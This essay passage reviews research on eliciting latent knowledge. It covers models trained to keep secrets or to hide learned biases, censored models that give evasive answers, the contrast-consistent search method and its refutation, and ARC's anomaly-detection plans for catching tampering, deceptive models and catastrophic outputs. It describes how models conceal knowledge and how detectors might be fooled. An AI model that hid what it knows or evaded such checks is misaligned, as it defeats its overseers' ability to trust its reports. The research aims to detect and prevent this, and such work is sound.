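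Training used about a million examples. In some, the oracle answered questions about the instructions a model was following. In others, it answered yes-or-no questions about a text, such as whether a statement was true or a review was positive. In the rest, it predicted the words just before or after the ones that produced the activations. All the activations came from the ordinary model, so the oracle had received none from a secret-keeper before the test.

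Karvonen and colleagues tested it on the secret-keeping models, including 20 Taboo models with different words. They gave it the activations from a prompt that hadn't revealed the secret and asked it one direct question. It named the Taboo word 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier white-box method. On the side constraint, it scored 59% compared with 52%, but was well behind the black-box methods that passed 90%. On the other two tasks, it matched or beat the best black-box results.

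A harder test used 100 fictional people. The researchers trained models on each person's favourite food, sport and so on, then gave the oracle the activations from a prompt containing only the person's name. It got about 14% of the facts right for the open models and 35% for Claude Haiku 3.5, compared with about 5% for an open model with no oracle training. The open models gave the right answer more than 80% of the time when asked directly. The oracle therefore extracted some information that wasn't in the text, but it missed most of what the model would have said if asked.

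It also guesses when it lacks the answer. It wasn't trained to express uncertainty, and Karvonen and colleagues report frequent wrong answers. An owner who asked such an oracle about the diamond would get a confident reply whether or not the oracle had the answer.

A better score would leave the original ambiguity. People knew the answers to the oracle's training questions, so it could have learned to recover the text from the activations and answer as a human reader would. Friedl and colleagues' impossibility theorem shows that correct answers to such questions can't alone guarantee that a reporter is honest about questions people can't answer. The tests on secrets and fictional people show that the oracle does more than recover the text, but they include no case in which a human reader would be confidently wrong.

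### Finding the knowledge or supplying it

*Split Personality Training* (Dietz, Wale and colleagues, 2026) trains a model to review its own work. The researchers train an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can switch on and off. The adapter stays off while the model answers a user, so it can't change how the model treats users. Then they switch it on and add a sentence that calls for an honest review, and the model writes one that ends in "pass" or "fail".

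The test used a copy of an auditing benchmark from Anthropic. The benchmark model is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that has learned to follow the odd biases of an imaginary scoring system, for example by mentioning a country's population where it isn't relevant. It has also learned never to reveal this. Half the replies in the test showed one of these biases.

| Reviewer | Biased replies it caught | Clean replies it passed | Average |
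|---|---|---|---|
| The biased model without the adapter | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama 3.3 70B | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| The biased model with the adapter | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

The paper's abstract compares 96% accuracy with a baseline of near 0%. But the model without the adapter approves every reply, so it scores zero on the biased replies and 50% on average. Ordinary Llama is a fairer comparison. It has no information about the imaginary scoring system and still catches nearly half the biased replies, so many of them must be noticeably odd even without that information.

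The improvement from 72.2% to 96.0% is large, but some of it may come from training the model to review well rather than from any self-knowledge. Dietz and colleagues could have tested this by giving ordinary Llama the same adapter training and having it review the same replies, but they don't report doing so. They also trained each version only once and reported the best of two to four review prompts.

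Another result raises the same doubt. In some versions, the adapter came on only after the reply was complete, so it worked from the exact internal states that had produced the reply. These versions averaged 84.8% and 87.3%. The 96% came from versions in which the model reread the whole conversation with the adapter on, which changed those states. If the reviews depended mainly on the model's original thoughts, we would expect the first group to do better.

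Dietz and colleagues tried to measure how much the reviews depend on surface clues. They gave Gemma, a smaller model, replies paired with the wrong instructions, such as a biased reply under neutral instructions. This lowered its accuracy by 9.2 percentage points when it had trained on its own replies, and by 4.5 points when both the training and the test used replies by another model, Qwen. Because Gemma didn't write Qwen's replies, they attribute the 4.7-point difference to Gemma's knowledge of its own reasoning. They call this estimate approximate, and it covers only the accuracy lost when the instructions were wrong. It doesn't explain the accuracy that remained.

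The content of the reviews is better evidence than the scores. In the reviews, the model often named the imaginary system's biases, and in many cases it cited the fictional Oxford study describing them. When the researchers switched on the adapter in an empty conversation, the model often listed its biases, such as asking German speakers for tips. It had no earlier reply from which to infer them, and ordinary Llama could hardly have guessed them. The paper gives examples rather than a success rate, but it seems clear that the training revealed some knowledge that the model had learned to deny.

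*MechELK* (Park, Choi and colleagues, 2026) reports an average accuracy of 84.7% across three benchmarks, one of them based on the quirky models, against 78.5% for contrast-consistent search. The results in its main table average about 83.4% and 74.0%, so the reported averages understate the method's advantage. The design has a more serious fault than this error.

Their method starts from the correct answer, which somebody who needed to elicit it wouldn't have. It picks out internal features that are more active for that answer than for the wrong ones, keeps those that make the model more likely to give it, and strengthens them until the model does. This might also push a model towards an answer it had never known. The natural check is to start from a wrong answer and see whether the method "elicits" that too. Without such a check, the accuracy figures are no evidence that the method can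 find out what a model knows.

### Asking for an evaluator nobody has

In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, developers describe each weak evaluator to the model during training so that they can later ask for the answer that would satisfy a better evaluator. This method does not involve hiding an answer.

The researchers tested the method on politics as well as on flattery and one-digit sums. They trained a small Llama model on partisan articles, each labeled with the evaluator's leaning, from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. They then tested the model with a label describing an unbiased evaluator, which had not appeared in training. The model treated the two sides of an issue evenly in 64.8% of cases, compared with 49.8% after the same training without labels and 49.4% with the labels shuffled.

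The shuffled labels are a good control because they show that the extra words in the prompt didn't cause the gain. However, the original model had scored 82.0% before this training, so the labels recovered about half of the loss caused by the partisan articles, and the model showed no new ability. Another AI, closely related to the one that wrote the articles, did the grading.

The experiment with sums has a weakness that matters more for ELK. During training, the researchers chose which version of the model to keep by testing it at a level of suggestibility they had left out of training. That test required knowing the right answers, as they did, so nobody could run it on questions that no available evaluator can answer.

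The paper also acknowledges that a model may not believe in an evaluator who doesn't exist. Told that its judge can see everything, the model might guess who will actually read the answer and write for that person. The paper replies that the description only has to reduce the model's uncertainty about how it will be evaluated. That may be enough to reduce flattery. But for the vault, the model would have to take seriously an evaluator who can see through tampering that no person has ever detected, and its training would never have rewarded it for doing so.

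### Concealment that came from ordinary training

Some commercial models conceal knowledge even though no experimenter trained them to. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (Casademunt, Cywiński and colleagues, 2026) studies Chinese models that often give false or evasive answers about subjects such as the Tiananmen Square protests. These models sometimes answer correctly, so they evidently have the knowledge.

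The researchers wrote 960 questions with the help of another AI and kept the 100 that one of the models, Qwen3 32B, answered least accurately. They used ten to adjust their methods and the other 90 for the test. An uncensored model supplied more than 1,500 facts for marking the answers, and a second model checked those facts. A grader then counted how many of the facts each answer mentioned and how many it contradicted.

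Several methods made the answers more truthful. One of the best was having the model continue plain text outside the usual chat format, and a similar method had worked on the planted secrets. Training the model to be honest about unrelated subjects also helped. Showing it examples of truthful answers helped too, although a similar approach with examples of revealed secrets had failed on the planted models. The strongest methods also worked on much larger models, including DeepSeek-R1, but none eliminated false answers.

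Detecting the falsehoods was easier than preventing them. A censored model asked to judge its own answers did nearly as well as an uncensored model. Linear probes trained on unrelated true and false statements did almost as well and used less compute.

This is probably the best evidence so far that results on models with planted knowledge carry over to other models, though the test conditions were fairly favorable. The researchers preferred questions that the model sometimes answered correctly over ones it always refused, and they could check the answers because the facts are in any good history of China.

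### What would show that success carries over

Planted secrets are narrow, usually a single word or fact, whereas a predictor's understanding of tampering in the vault example might be spread through much of what it knows about cameras and light. Planted secrets are also recent, because the model learns them in a short final stage of training. And they fit human concepts, because somebody had to write them down. An experimenter can't plant a fact that no human can express, so no model with planted knowledge can reproduce ontology mismatch in its severe form.

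Researchers could address the first two differences by planting the same fact in several ways, from a quick final adjustment to a few sentences scattered throughout a model's training, and measuring how fast each elicitation method's success declines. The little evidence so far isn't encouraging, since white-box success on Taboo collapsed after one change to the training data. A method that worked equally well however the fact was planted would be much easier to trust on knowledge that nobody planted.

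Researchers could also rank a set of methods on planted models, publish the ranking, and then test the same methods on censored models. If the ranking held across several kinds of concealment, planted models would be a useful guide even if the absolute scores differed. The reversal with worked examples suggests that the ranking might hold only partly.

Neither experiment would separate a direct translator from a human simulator. That requires some test questions that the people who label the training data get wrong, with the right answers known to someone else and withheld from training. Chess endgames would work, because computers have solved every position with seven pieces or fewer and strong players misjudge some of them. Researchers could train a network to play these endings well, train a reporter only on positions that club players judge correctly, and then ask it about positions that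 grandmasters get wrong. A human simulator would repeat the grandmasters' mistakes. If a reporter instead gave the network's better judgement, and kept doing so in other fields where people are predictably wrong, that would be evidence about knowledge the evaluator lacks. None of the studies on planted models has produced a result like this.

### Measurable progress, and the worst case

Models with planted knowledge have made part of empirical ELK measurable. The best white-box score on the same Taboo models rose from 4% to 21% within about two months. The work needed little compute, and training the smallest oracle took ten hours on one high-end processor. Karvonen and colleagues found that more varied training data improved the results in ten of 12 comparisons. Researchers can also catch one another's mistakes, as they did with the traces in the first Taboo models. This progress shows that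 researchers can tell good methods from bad ones, so the shortage of belief labels doesn't make all empirical work intractable.

The existing tests may soon stop being useful. Simple black-box methods already find two of the three secrets over 90% of the time, which leaves little room to show that another method is better. Further work will teach us more only if some of it goes into testing with secrets that are harder to find and more like those a real model might have.

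A worst-case ELK method has to work however a model thinks, so failing on any planted model that really holds its secret would refute it. Success on planted models would show very little, because the breaker can always describe a different model.

The experiments are more useful to someone who has already relaxed the standard and wants to know how often training finds the honest reporter. The quirky models provide a little evidence that it sometimes does. Probes on their middle layers could have learned to predict the model's next answer, but mostly learned to track the truth, even though the training data didn't favour either. But the alternative in those experiments only had to reproduce Bob's simple mistakes, and a reporter that simulates a careful human expert might be much harder to avoid.

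## Do slow feedback and hard-to-publish results hold the work back?

Feedback on an idea for ELK comes either as a counterexample on paper or as a score from an experiment. Both can arrive quickly, but it can take much longer to find out whether the feedback was right.

### A game without a referee

The breaker may think of a counterexample within minutes, but the two players must decide for themselves who has won. Christiano and colleagues write that they very rarely need to make a strategy or counterexample fully precise to "feel like we know who is going to win". They compare this to a mathematician leaving a proof informal because somebody could formalise it if necessary. If a vague counterexample resisted every attempt to make it precise, they would conclude that they had trusted their intuitions too far.

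The judgement that a proposal has failed can come long after the counterexample. One of Christiano's earlier proposals, iterated amplification, breaks a task into pieces small enough for people to judge. In the comments on *My research methodology*, Rohin Shah recalled that people had raised a hard case for it in about 2016, translating between two languages when everyone involved knows only one of them. Shah thought a later Christiano essay mostly stated the same objection more clearly, and asked what had changed to make it count as a failure. Christiano replied that he had probably always been able to tell some story about how the method might fail, but that until mid-2017 he had thought it plausible that something like it would work without too many big changes.

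An experiment at least produces a number that doesn't depend on anyone's intuition, but that number can still measure the wrong thing. The best-documented case in ELK is contrast-consistent search (CCS), the early method that relied on coherence.

### Looking for truth without labels

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, wanted to find out what a model knows without giving the model or the probe any correct answers. They wrote out each yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No", and recorded the model's activations on both versions. Then they subtracted the average "Yes" activation from each "Yes" activation, and did the same for "No", so that a probe couldn't simply detect which word came last.

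The probe turns each activation into a probability that the text is true. Let *p*⁺ be its probability for the "Yes" version and *p*⁻ its probability for the "No" version. Training minimises

```
loss = average over questions of  [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²
```

The first term penalises inconsistency, since the two probabilities should add up to 1. The second penalises uncertainty. A probe that gives 0.5 to both versions is consistent but has a loss of 0.25, while one that gives 0.95 and 0.05 has a loss of 0.0025.

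The formula contains no labels for truth, which made the method exciting for ELK. If it worked, it might work just as well on questions that no person can answer. In a companion post, *How “Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision” Fits Into a Broader Alignment Scheme* (2022), Burns suggested that researchers might be able to recover a model's superhuman beliefs from its internal representations.

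Across five models and ten datasets, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and correcting for any bias towards one answer. The average excludes a sixth model because it had trained on nine of the ten datasets. A probe trained with the correct labels got 83.7%, so the activations contained a good deal of information that CCS missed.

A smaller experiment looked more like ELK. The researchers began the prompt with wrongly answered questions, hoping the model would keep answering wrongly. This had little effect on most models, but UnifiedQA's accuracy fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while the accuracy of CCS on the same model went from 82.1% to 83.8%. The probe seemed to have found latent knowledge even when the model's output contradicted it.

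Burns and colleagues explained these results by arguing that truth is consistent in a way that few other features of a language model are likely to be. The accuracy figures have held up reasonably well, but this explanation hasn't.

### A year of corrections

R. Huben raised the first doubts within the month, in a December 2022 forum post. Huben suggested that language models might contain many truth-like features, because they are good at playing roles, and that CCS might find any of them.

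Three months later, Roger (2023), in *What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find*, tested untrained probes with random settings. They averaged 75% accuracy on some easy datasets. The CCS loss doesn't determine which of a probe's two groups of answers is the true one, so Burns and colleagues scored each probe by whichever reading gave the higher accuracy, which also raises the scores of random probes. CCS still did clearly better than random probes, and a reply defending the paper pointed out that going from 75% to 95% cuts errors by four-fifths. But anyone who had compared CCS with a coin toss had overestimated how much it had found.

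Roger also trained a series of 20 probes, each restricted to a direction in the activations at right angles to all the earlier ones. Average accuracy fell only slightly over the series. On UnifiedQA, removing the first direction lowered it from 92% to 91%. The method did not show which of those directions, if any, was the model's belief.

The oddest of these findings was that the trained probes sometimes had a higher loss on new questions than a probe that ignored the question and always gave a probability of 0.4, which would have a loss of 0.2. The trained probes often violated the consistency that was supposed to explain their success, but still got the right answer.

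In May 2023 Scott Emmons used the original paper's figures to point out that the consistency requirement might not matter much. Principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most, was about 97–98% as effective on the same pairs of texts.

The full refutation came in December. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the CCS loss has no preference for knowledge. Take any yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether it contains an even number of letters, and let *h* be 1 if it does and 0 if it doesn't. Now consider a probe with *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*:

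```
[h − (1 − (1 − h))]² + [min(h, 1 − h)]² = 0 + 0
```

A probe that counts letters therefore gets a perfect loss, just as one that detects truth does. A second theorem extends this to imperfect probes. Once a small bias in the original formula is corrected, one can take any probe and build another that has exactly the same loss but sorts the questions in any way one likes.

The theorems don't establish whether training would find such a probe, or whether a simple linear probe could express it. Farquhar and colleagues therefore tested whether CCS and two simpler methods would pick up another feature instead of truth. They used film reviews, which all three methods normally sorted well into positive and negative, and added the word "Banana" to the end of a random half of the prompts and "Shed" to the other half. All three methods dropped to 50% accuracy on the reviews. Of the 50 CCS probes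 they had trained, which differed only in their random starting values, many now perfectly separated the "Banana" prompts from the "Shed" prompts.

Texts in real datasets don't end in "Shed", so the next test used a more natural prompt. It mentioned Alice, an expert whose answers everybody copies, and gave an opinion of hers that the researchers had chosen at random. The methods predicted Alice's opinion regardless of the review. In a third test, Alice gave no opinion on the text, but earlier examples showed her answering wrongly about companies because she dislikes capitalism. Almost half the CCS probes gave her wrong answer about companies, though the simpler methods were mostly accurate.

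Alice looks a lot like a small human simulator, though the experiments don't quite establish that, as Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge. In the test with her stated opinion, for example, a probe could succeed by checking whether the same word, "positive" or "negative", appeared in two places. They also make a more general argument about future methods, which is that a powerful model will probably represent the beliefs of many people, since this helps it predict what they write. Those beliefs will be about as consistent as the model's own, so adding more consistency requirements may do little to separate the two.

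### What exposed the error

The correction took about twelve months from the first preprint, or three if one counts Roger's post as the point when the evidence shifted. The delay came from the time it took to think of the right test and convince people that it mattered, not from waiting for a better model or a new technique. Random probes, principal component analysis and an extra word in the prompt were all available in December 2022, and the proof of the first theorem takes a few lines.

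This is a reason to use the two kinds of feedback together. Someone playing the breaker, shown the CCS loss and asked for a different feature that satisfies it, might well have found one the same afternoon, as Huben more or less did. But researchers can more easily set aside the worry that other features might exist while the method is scoring well than after an experiment shows it classifying by the words "banana" and "shed".

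The scores could also mislead readers about whether a probe has found hidden knowledge. In a talk on *Cognitive Dissonance*, Stephen Casper argued that when a probe beats the model's own answers, it probably hasn't found hidden knowledge. The probe's advantage seems to come mostly from calibration, because it has had many examples of the task and the model has had none. Casper's point applies most clearly to probes trained with labels, but it also matters for CCS, because CCS gains only four percentage points over the model's answers.

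Later researchers did at least benefit from the mistake. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) builds on the refutation. CCS removes the most prominent difference between the two versions of a question, which is the final word, and assumes that the next most prominent difference is knowledge. The paper tries to repair the method for cases where that assumption fails. Farquhar and colleagues also asked for experimental testbeds for ELK, and Mallen and colleagues released their quirky models the same month.

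The underlying problem remains. *3 challenges and 2 hopes for the safety of unsupervised elicitation* (2026), which Anthropic also published on its Alignment Science Blog, credits Farquhar and colleagues and lists prominent features other than truth among the challenges that most current methods are likely to face. One remedy it considers is to find several candidate predictors on hard questions without labels, then use easy questions with labels to choose the truthful one. This should rule out predictors that track irrelevant words such as "banana" and "shed", but not a good human simulator, which also answers the easy questions correctly.

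### Will the feedback come in time?

CCS failed on models that posed no danger, and researchers had a year to work out why. Future failures may involve dangerous models or leave less time to study them. In December 2022, the month of the CCS paper, Christiano debated this with Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture, an AI safety company. Christiano said his own work, which was essentially ELK, focused on cases where an AI that makes plans understands some consequence of a plan, but the AI helping people check the plan doesn't use that understanding when it answers their questions.

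Alfour expected usable feedback to be scarce. He said people are bad at breaking big concepts like intelligence or alignment into tractable parts without many measurements to guide them, and bad at agreeing about such concepts. He also thought AI systems would start storing information differently once they left the lab. A model might learn to keep notes on the internet, and a tool that looks only at its weights would miss them.

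Christiano disagreed that feedback is hard to get. He thought researchers could almost certainly study reward hacking before it became dangerous, and could measure whether a remedy worked. Reward hacking happens when a model earns a high score in a way its designers didn't intend. He was less sure about models that behave well only until they can pursue other goals, but thought people could more likely than not study that problem in the lab in the same way if it arises. Most methods also depend on smaller claims that researchers can test early. For example, if a method requires people to understand part of a model's internals, researchers can check whether they understand that part in existing models.

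He did concede that a failure in the lab alarms institutions less than a real one, and that deceptive models might never turn up in the lab. Their main disagreement, which they didn't settle, was about timing. Christiano kept asking why a change in how models represent things should arrive at about the same time as a catastrophe. If such changes happen often, researchers can study the early ones. Alfour didn't expect the two to coincide exactly, but he thought there would be too little time between them to learn much.

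The history of CCS supports Christiano's side better on whether feedback exists. Researchers were able to find the flaw using harmless models, and a flaw of that kind would matter in dangerous ones. Alfour could fairly reply that researchers looking at the same scores took a year to agree on what they meant. Moreover, the researchers already knew the right answers in every test, and in the most revealing tests they had planted the competing feature themselves. They could do neither with tampering that no human can detect, so a method might pass every such test and still miss that tampering.

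A more basic complaint is that ELK doesn't suggest experiments in the first place. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes two weeks that a researcher with a background in statistical physics spent at ARC. ELK was the only part of ARC's work the researcher knew about beforehand. It made sense philosophically, but the researcher "had trouble translating it" into experiments on current models. ARC had changed its agenda by the time of the visit, and its problems now seemed "astonishingly concrete". Much of the day-to-day work was arguing about combinatorics at a whiteboard.

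This is one person's recollection, and the difficulty isn't universal. The teams that built quirky models and secret-keepers did turn ELK into experiments, but that took some invention, because the 2021 report describes a diamond in a vault and a list of broken strategies, none of which a newcomer can run on a computer. If a trained physicist who was following AI safety couldn't find a way to start, other capable people may have given up at the same point, though nobody seems to have counted them.

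### Where the work appeared

The publication objection predicts that ELK research should have trouble finding venues, especially when it fails. The record is more mixed than that.

ARC released the ELK report as a Google document, and Christiano's methodology essay first appeared on Medium, a blogging site. Neither counts for much as a university publication. But ARC chose these formats, and it isn't clear that it ever offered the work to a journal, so the formats are weak evidence that journals would have refused it. Many people also read the report, judging by the number of entries for ARC's prize.

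The CCS paper, by Burns and colleagues, was published more conventionally, first as a preprint and then as a poster at ICLR, one of the main machine learning conferences. Burns made the conceptual case for CCS in the companion post, written for an alignment audience. The conference may have been willing to accept the experiments but not the reasons for caring about them. Burns may equally have put the argument where the people most likely to engage with it would see it.

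Two of the negative results on CCS reached academic or professional audiences. Levinstein and Herrmann reported that CCS and another method "fail to generalize in very basic ways" in *Still no lie detector for language models*, which appeared in *Philosophical Studies*. Farquhar and colleagues released their refutation as a preprint, and Varma (2024) presented it the following July in a talk, *Challenges With Unsupervised LLM Knowledge Discovery*. Farquhar's team had been keen to use CCS, but by the end they thought it more than 95% likely that the method would not directly help align AI, and they published that conclusion under Google DeepMind's name.

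Informal publication also served some of the functions of peer review. Roger noted in a forum post that a prominent figure in the CCS paper was misleading because it showed results on the training data without labeling them as such. The CCS team thanked Roger in the comments and said that the final conference version already had the correction. When Farquhar and colleagues reviewed earlier criticism of CCS, three of the critiques they cited were forum posts.

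All this concerns one well-known method, and a refutation of a well-known method is probably the easiest kind of negative result to publish. A student who spends six months on an obscure idea that doesn't work has a much harder time publishing that result. A survey of published work omits papers that reviewers rejected or that nobody wrote. The people planning a journal for alignment believe that good foundational work is going without proper review. They may be right, but there don't seem to be figures on how much.

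### Work that is hard to explain

ARC published little about its plans for several years, and David Matolcsi thinks his own delay in writing them up was a big part of the reason. He worked there as a theoretical researcher from October 2023 to January 2025, and soon after joining he volunteered, with ARC's support, to write up the research agenda for the public. But he kept failing to describe the plans in a way that sounded right to Christiano and Mark Xu, who understood them best. He put off publishing until he understood their views better, but that never happened, and he finished the write-up only after leaving.

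Matolcsi worked full-time at ARC with access to the people who devised the agenda, but in over a year he couldn't state it to their satisfaction. No journal or reviewer was involved, so a new journal wouldn't have helped him, though a more definite agenda might have. He had become very sceptical of the plan by the time he left, which may colour his account, and he warns that he may still be misrepresenting it. However, a researcher at ARC replied that his posts described the overall plan well, so it was possible to explain after all.

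Tractability suffers more when an agenda is hard to explain than when it is hard to publish. Outsiders can't find mistakes in a plan they haven't seen, and in worst-case theory other people's judgement is the only check. Difficulty in explaining the agenda also limits how much funding can help, because hiring ten more researchers won't produce ten times the progress if each needs many months of conversation with two particular people.

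Some work goes unpublished because it isn't worth reading. A paper about a strategy that fails on a counterexample ARC has already described would teach people very little. A failure teaches more if it reveals a new obstacle, or shows that a popular method works for a different reason than people thought, as happened with CCS.

### The pull of easier problems

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, thinks incentives hold the work back more than any lack of venues does. In *The Field of AI Alignment* (2024), he imagines two newcomers with similar training. One spends a few months on ELK, comes to understand why it is hard, correctly concludes that she is getting nowhere, and moves to AI governance. The other works on debate between AI systems, gets some modest results, feels he is making progress, and carries on, and funders keep paying him. If this happens across a field, he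 argues, most people end up working on whatever yields results, whether or not it matters.

Wentworth adds a third newcomer to show that people also steer themselves away from the hard part of a problem. This newcomer notices that sensor tampering can destroy the feedback she would need to solve the problem, and briefly wonders whether anyone could do without that feedback. Wentworth considers this question the real core of ELK. The newcomer sees nowhere to start, so she turns to an easier version and then finds a justification for the switch.

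These people are invented, and Wentworth offers no data on how many real people they resemble. He says he takes it for granted that most of the field works on the wrong problems. The mechanism is still plausible, and it would make a shortage of people working on worst-case ELK hard to interpret. Many may have tried it and found it intractable, or funders may drop anyone who has nothing to show after a few months. The newcomer who gave up had learned something about why ELK is hard, but not in a form that would earn her another grant.

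He proposes recruiting people with stronger technical backgrounds, roughly at the level of a physicist a few years past a doctorate, because in his experience they do see where to start. The case of ARC's visitor slightly supports this. A physicist had arranged the invitation, and ARC had chosen problems that suited a training in statistical physics. The visitor went home hoping to keep working on those problems, but they were not the ones in the 2021 report.

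## What happened when the Alignment Research Center changed its goal?

At the end of 2021, Christiano and colleagues hoped to either make significant progress on ELK within a year or get a clear sense of why it is hard. By late 2022, ARC had neither a solution nor a general account of the difficulty, though it had settled on an approach. It has since changed its immediate goal again, and several of the same people are still involved. ARC's record is the best available test of whether the trouble came from the problem or from its framing, because if ELK was only badly framed, a better question should have led to progress on it.

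### The normal reason for seeing a diamond

The 2021 report's top candidate for a solution was to examine why a model's outputs are consistent. According to the Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022), ARC moved almost entirely to this idea over the next year.

In the vault example, developers would start with footage in which the diamond appears safe and is safe. Such footage follows a very specific pattern. Millions of pixels form the image of a diamond, several cameras show it from consistent angles, and it hardly changes between frames. The developers would then look for an explanation of how the predictor's internal computation produces this pattern. If the predictor simulates physics, the explanation might be that the cameras pick up light reflected from a stable arrangement of atoms.

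Suppose a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames of video. The picture doesn't change, but the usual explanation no longer applies. The image is stable only because the robber built an object that reflects light in the same way. A system that compared each new forecast with the usual explanation could raise an alarm. ARC calls this mechanistic anomaly detection, which means flagging an output that looks normal but has an unusual internal cause.

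The approach avoids two of the obstacles from the 2021 game of proposals and counterexamples. The method learns only from cases where nothing is wrong, so nobody has to label examples of undetectable tampering. It also doesn't involve training a reporter to answer questions, so training can't produce a human simulator by mistake. ARC also hoped to use the method on a model that behaves well in training and plans to misbehave later, since the model's good and bad behaviour would have different causes.

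To decide what counts as unusual, ARC proposed a rule that doesn't require anyone to know which causes are bad. Suppose the diamond appears safe in training for three reasons (the numbers are invented):

| Why the diamond appears safe | Share of training cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| The locks stop a thief | 9.5% |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.5% |

The developers don't have this table, but they are confident that tampering accounts for at most 1% of cases. They therefore consider every set of reasons that covers at least 99% of cases. The first two reasons cover 99.5%, so they might be the only good reasons, and a forecast that depends on the third is suspicious. A forecast that depends on the locks is fine, because any set without the locks covers at most 90.5%.

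If nobody had tried to steal the diamond during training, the locks would also be an unusual reason for the normal camera reading, and the rule would flag a new defence as well as tampering. ARC suggested adding a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. When a defence works, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is there. When a robber tampers with both, the diamond is no longer what links the two readings. The developers could therefore look for the nearest cause that the readings share. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it knew what its explanations would look like.

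### Arguments weaker than proofs

ARC didn't yet have an adequate definition of "explanation". It wanted to formalise the heuristic arguments that mathematicians use when they can't prove something, since nobody expects to prove why a large network forecasts what it does.

The twin prime conjecture, that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by two, is a good example. Around a number *N*, roughly one number in ln *N* is prime, which near a million is about one in 14. If whether *n* is prime had no bearing on whether *n* + 2 is, about one number in 190 there would start a pair. Pairs get rarer as numbers get larger, but slowly enough that the expected total grows without limit. Mathematicians generally find arguments of this kind convincing, although they are not proofs. Accounting for more structure can also improve the estimate. For example, *n* and *n* + 2 are either both even or both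 odd, so their chances of being prime are not independent.

ARC wanted a formal language for such arguments and a search procedure that would find them for a neural network during training. The resulting heuristic explanation could be as large as the network. No human would have to understand it, because another algorithm would use it.

The plan relies on what ARC calls the no-coincidence principle, the belief that any surprising mathematical pattern has an explanation not much longer than its statement. David Matolcsi, a former ARC researcher, finds this dubious. Mathematicians overwhelmingly believe the Hadamard conjecture, which concerns certain grids of 1s and −1s, but he and his colleagues couldn't find a simple argument for it. ARC therefore had to believe either that the conjecture is false or that everyone has missed the explanation.

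### Matolcsi's objections

Matolcsi published three posts in 2025 on the problems he saw in the plan. ARC recommends them on its site, in *Obstacles in ARC's research agenda*.

Matolcsi's biggest worry was about facts that a model picks up from its data. GPT-2, an early language model, follows "Barack" with "Obama" because of American history. Studying GPT-2's weights won't reveal that reason, so anyone explaining the model has to accept the fact as given. Matolcsi calls such facts empirical regularities. But someone could also accept as given that the model behaves well whenever a prompt asks it to. A model that was only pretending to be good would then pass, and the explanation would be useless for safety. ARC needed a way to separate the two kinds of fact, and Matolcsi didn't think it had one.

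He also asked how the search would select what to explain. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, but not that gravity accounts for both. A search that prefers deeper explanations might use up its computation rediscovering Newton's theory, which the model never learned, before reaching anything related to deception. ARC's usual answer was that an explanation needs to contain only as much knowledge as the model does. Matolcsi never understood how to make that precise, and the answer seems to bring back the question of what a network believes.

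Another problem was false alarms. Suppose a robber attacks with a swarm of tiny robots, which never happened in training, and the vault's AI builds its own swarm and saves the diamond. Matolcsi doubted that any rule would treat this as the usual reason for seeing a diamond and still flag tampering. His colleagues agreed that such cases would set off false alarms but expected them to be rare. Matolcsi thought even a slightly different kind of drill might set one off.

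ARC's proposal for detecting tampering assumed that tampering is fragile. If someone deleted half the actions in an honest defence, the thief might get the diamond, but all the cameras would show the same thing. If they did the same to a plan to tamper, one camera might show a diamond and another an empty pedestal. Matolcsi thought this was clever, but he pointed out that the thief might be tampering as well. Half of an honest defence could then leave half the cameras unprotected, and their pictures would disagree even though the AI had not tampered with them. ARC acknowledged this problem and had no solution.

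Most of these objections are hard to settle because they concern algorithms that nobody had written. Matolcsi considered this vagueness more worrying than any single obstacle. He put the chance that the full plan would work at about zero, while his colleagues usually said 10–20%. One of them replied that a formal framework for explaining neural networks would be valuable even if the plan for using it changed. After more thought, the same colleague conceded that no realistic use of the framework in alignment could avoid the question of empirical regularities.

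### A goal with a benchmark

In 2025 the Alignment Research Center (ARC) reorganised its work around a narrower aim, set out in *Competing with sampling* (2025). Suppose developers have a catastrophe detector, perhaps a team of AI systems that carefully investigates another AI's outputs. They want to train that AI until the detector would almost never go off, so they need to know how likely it is to go off. They could estimate this by running the AI on many random inputs and counting how often the detector goes off, but this takes far too long if catastrophes are rare.

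Knowing how the system works can help enormously. Say the detector goes off only if three things are all true of an output, each with a probability of one in a million. If the structure of the system shows that the three are independent, then

```
chance of all three   =  10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶  =  10⁻¹⁸
samples without this knowledge  ≈  10¹⁸
samples with it                 ≈  3 × 10⁶
```

Three million samples are enough to estimate the three probabilities separately, and multiplying them gives the chance that all three events happen together. This shortcut works only if the events are independent. If a single hidden cause produced all three, the true chance could be as high as one in a million, a trillion times the estimate. A model planning a coup would be such a cause, so the explanation has to be right about how the parts of the network are related.

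ARC's general claim is the matching sampling principle. It states that for any network design *M*, there is an estimator that can work out the network's average output from its structure at least as well as random sampling could. The estimator receives the network's parameters, an explanation no more than a constant factor longer than those parameters, and a tolerance ε. It has to meet two numerical conditions:

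```
running time   ≤  constant × (1/ε²) × time to run M once
squared error  ≤  ε² × variance of M's output
```

Running the network on 1/ε² random inputs and averaging the results would take about this long and have about this much error. With ε = 0.01, for instance, the estimator can run for as long as about 10,000 runs of the network would take. If the network outputs 1 half the time and 0 otherwise, the variance is 0.25, so the squared error can be at most 0.000025, which corresponds to a typical error of half a percentage point.

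So far, nothing prevents the explanation from simply containing the answer. ARC therefore splits the input into two parts, chooses one of them, the context, at random and holds it fixed. The estimator has to give the average output for that context, and it must meet the error condition on average over all contexts. An explanation of limited length can't list the answer for every context, so it has to describe something general about the network.

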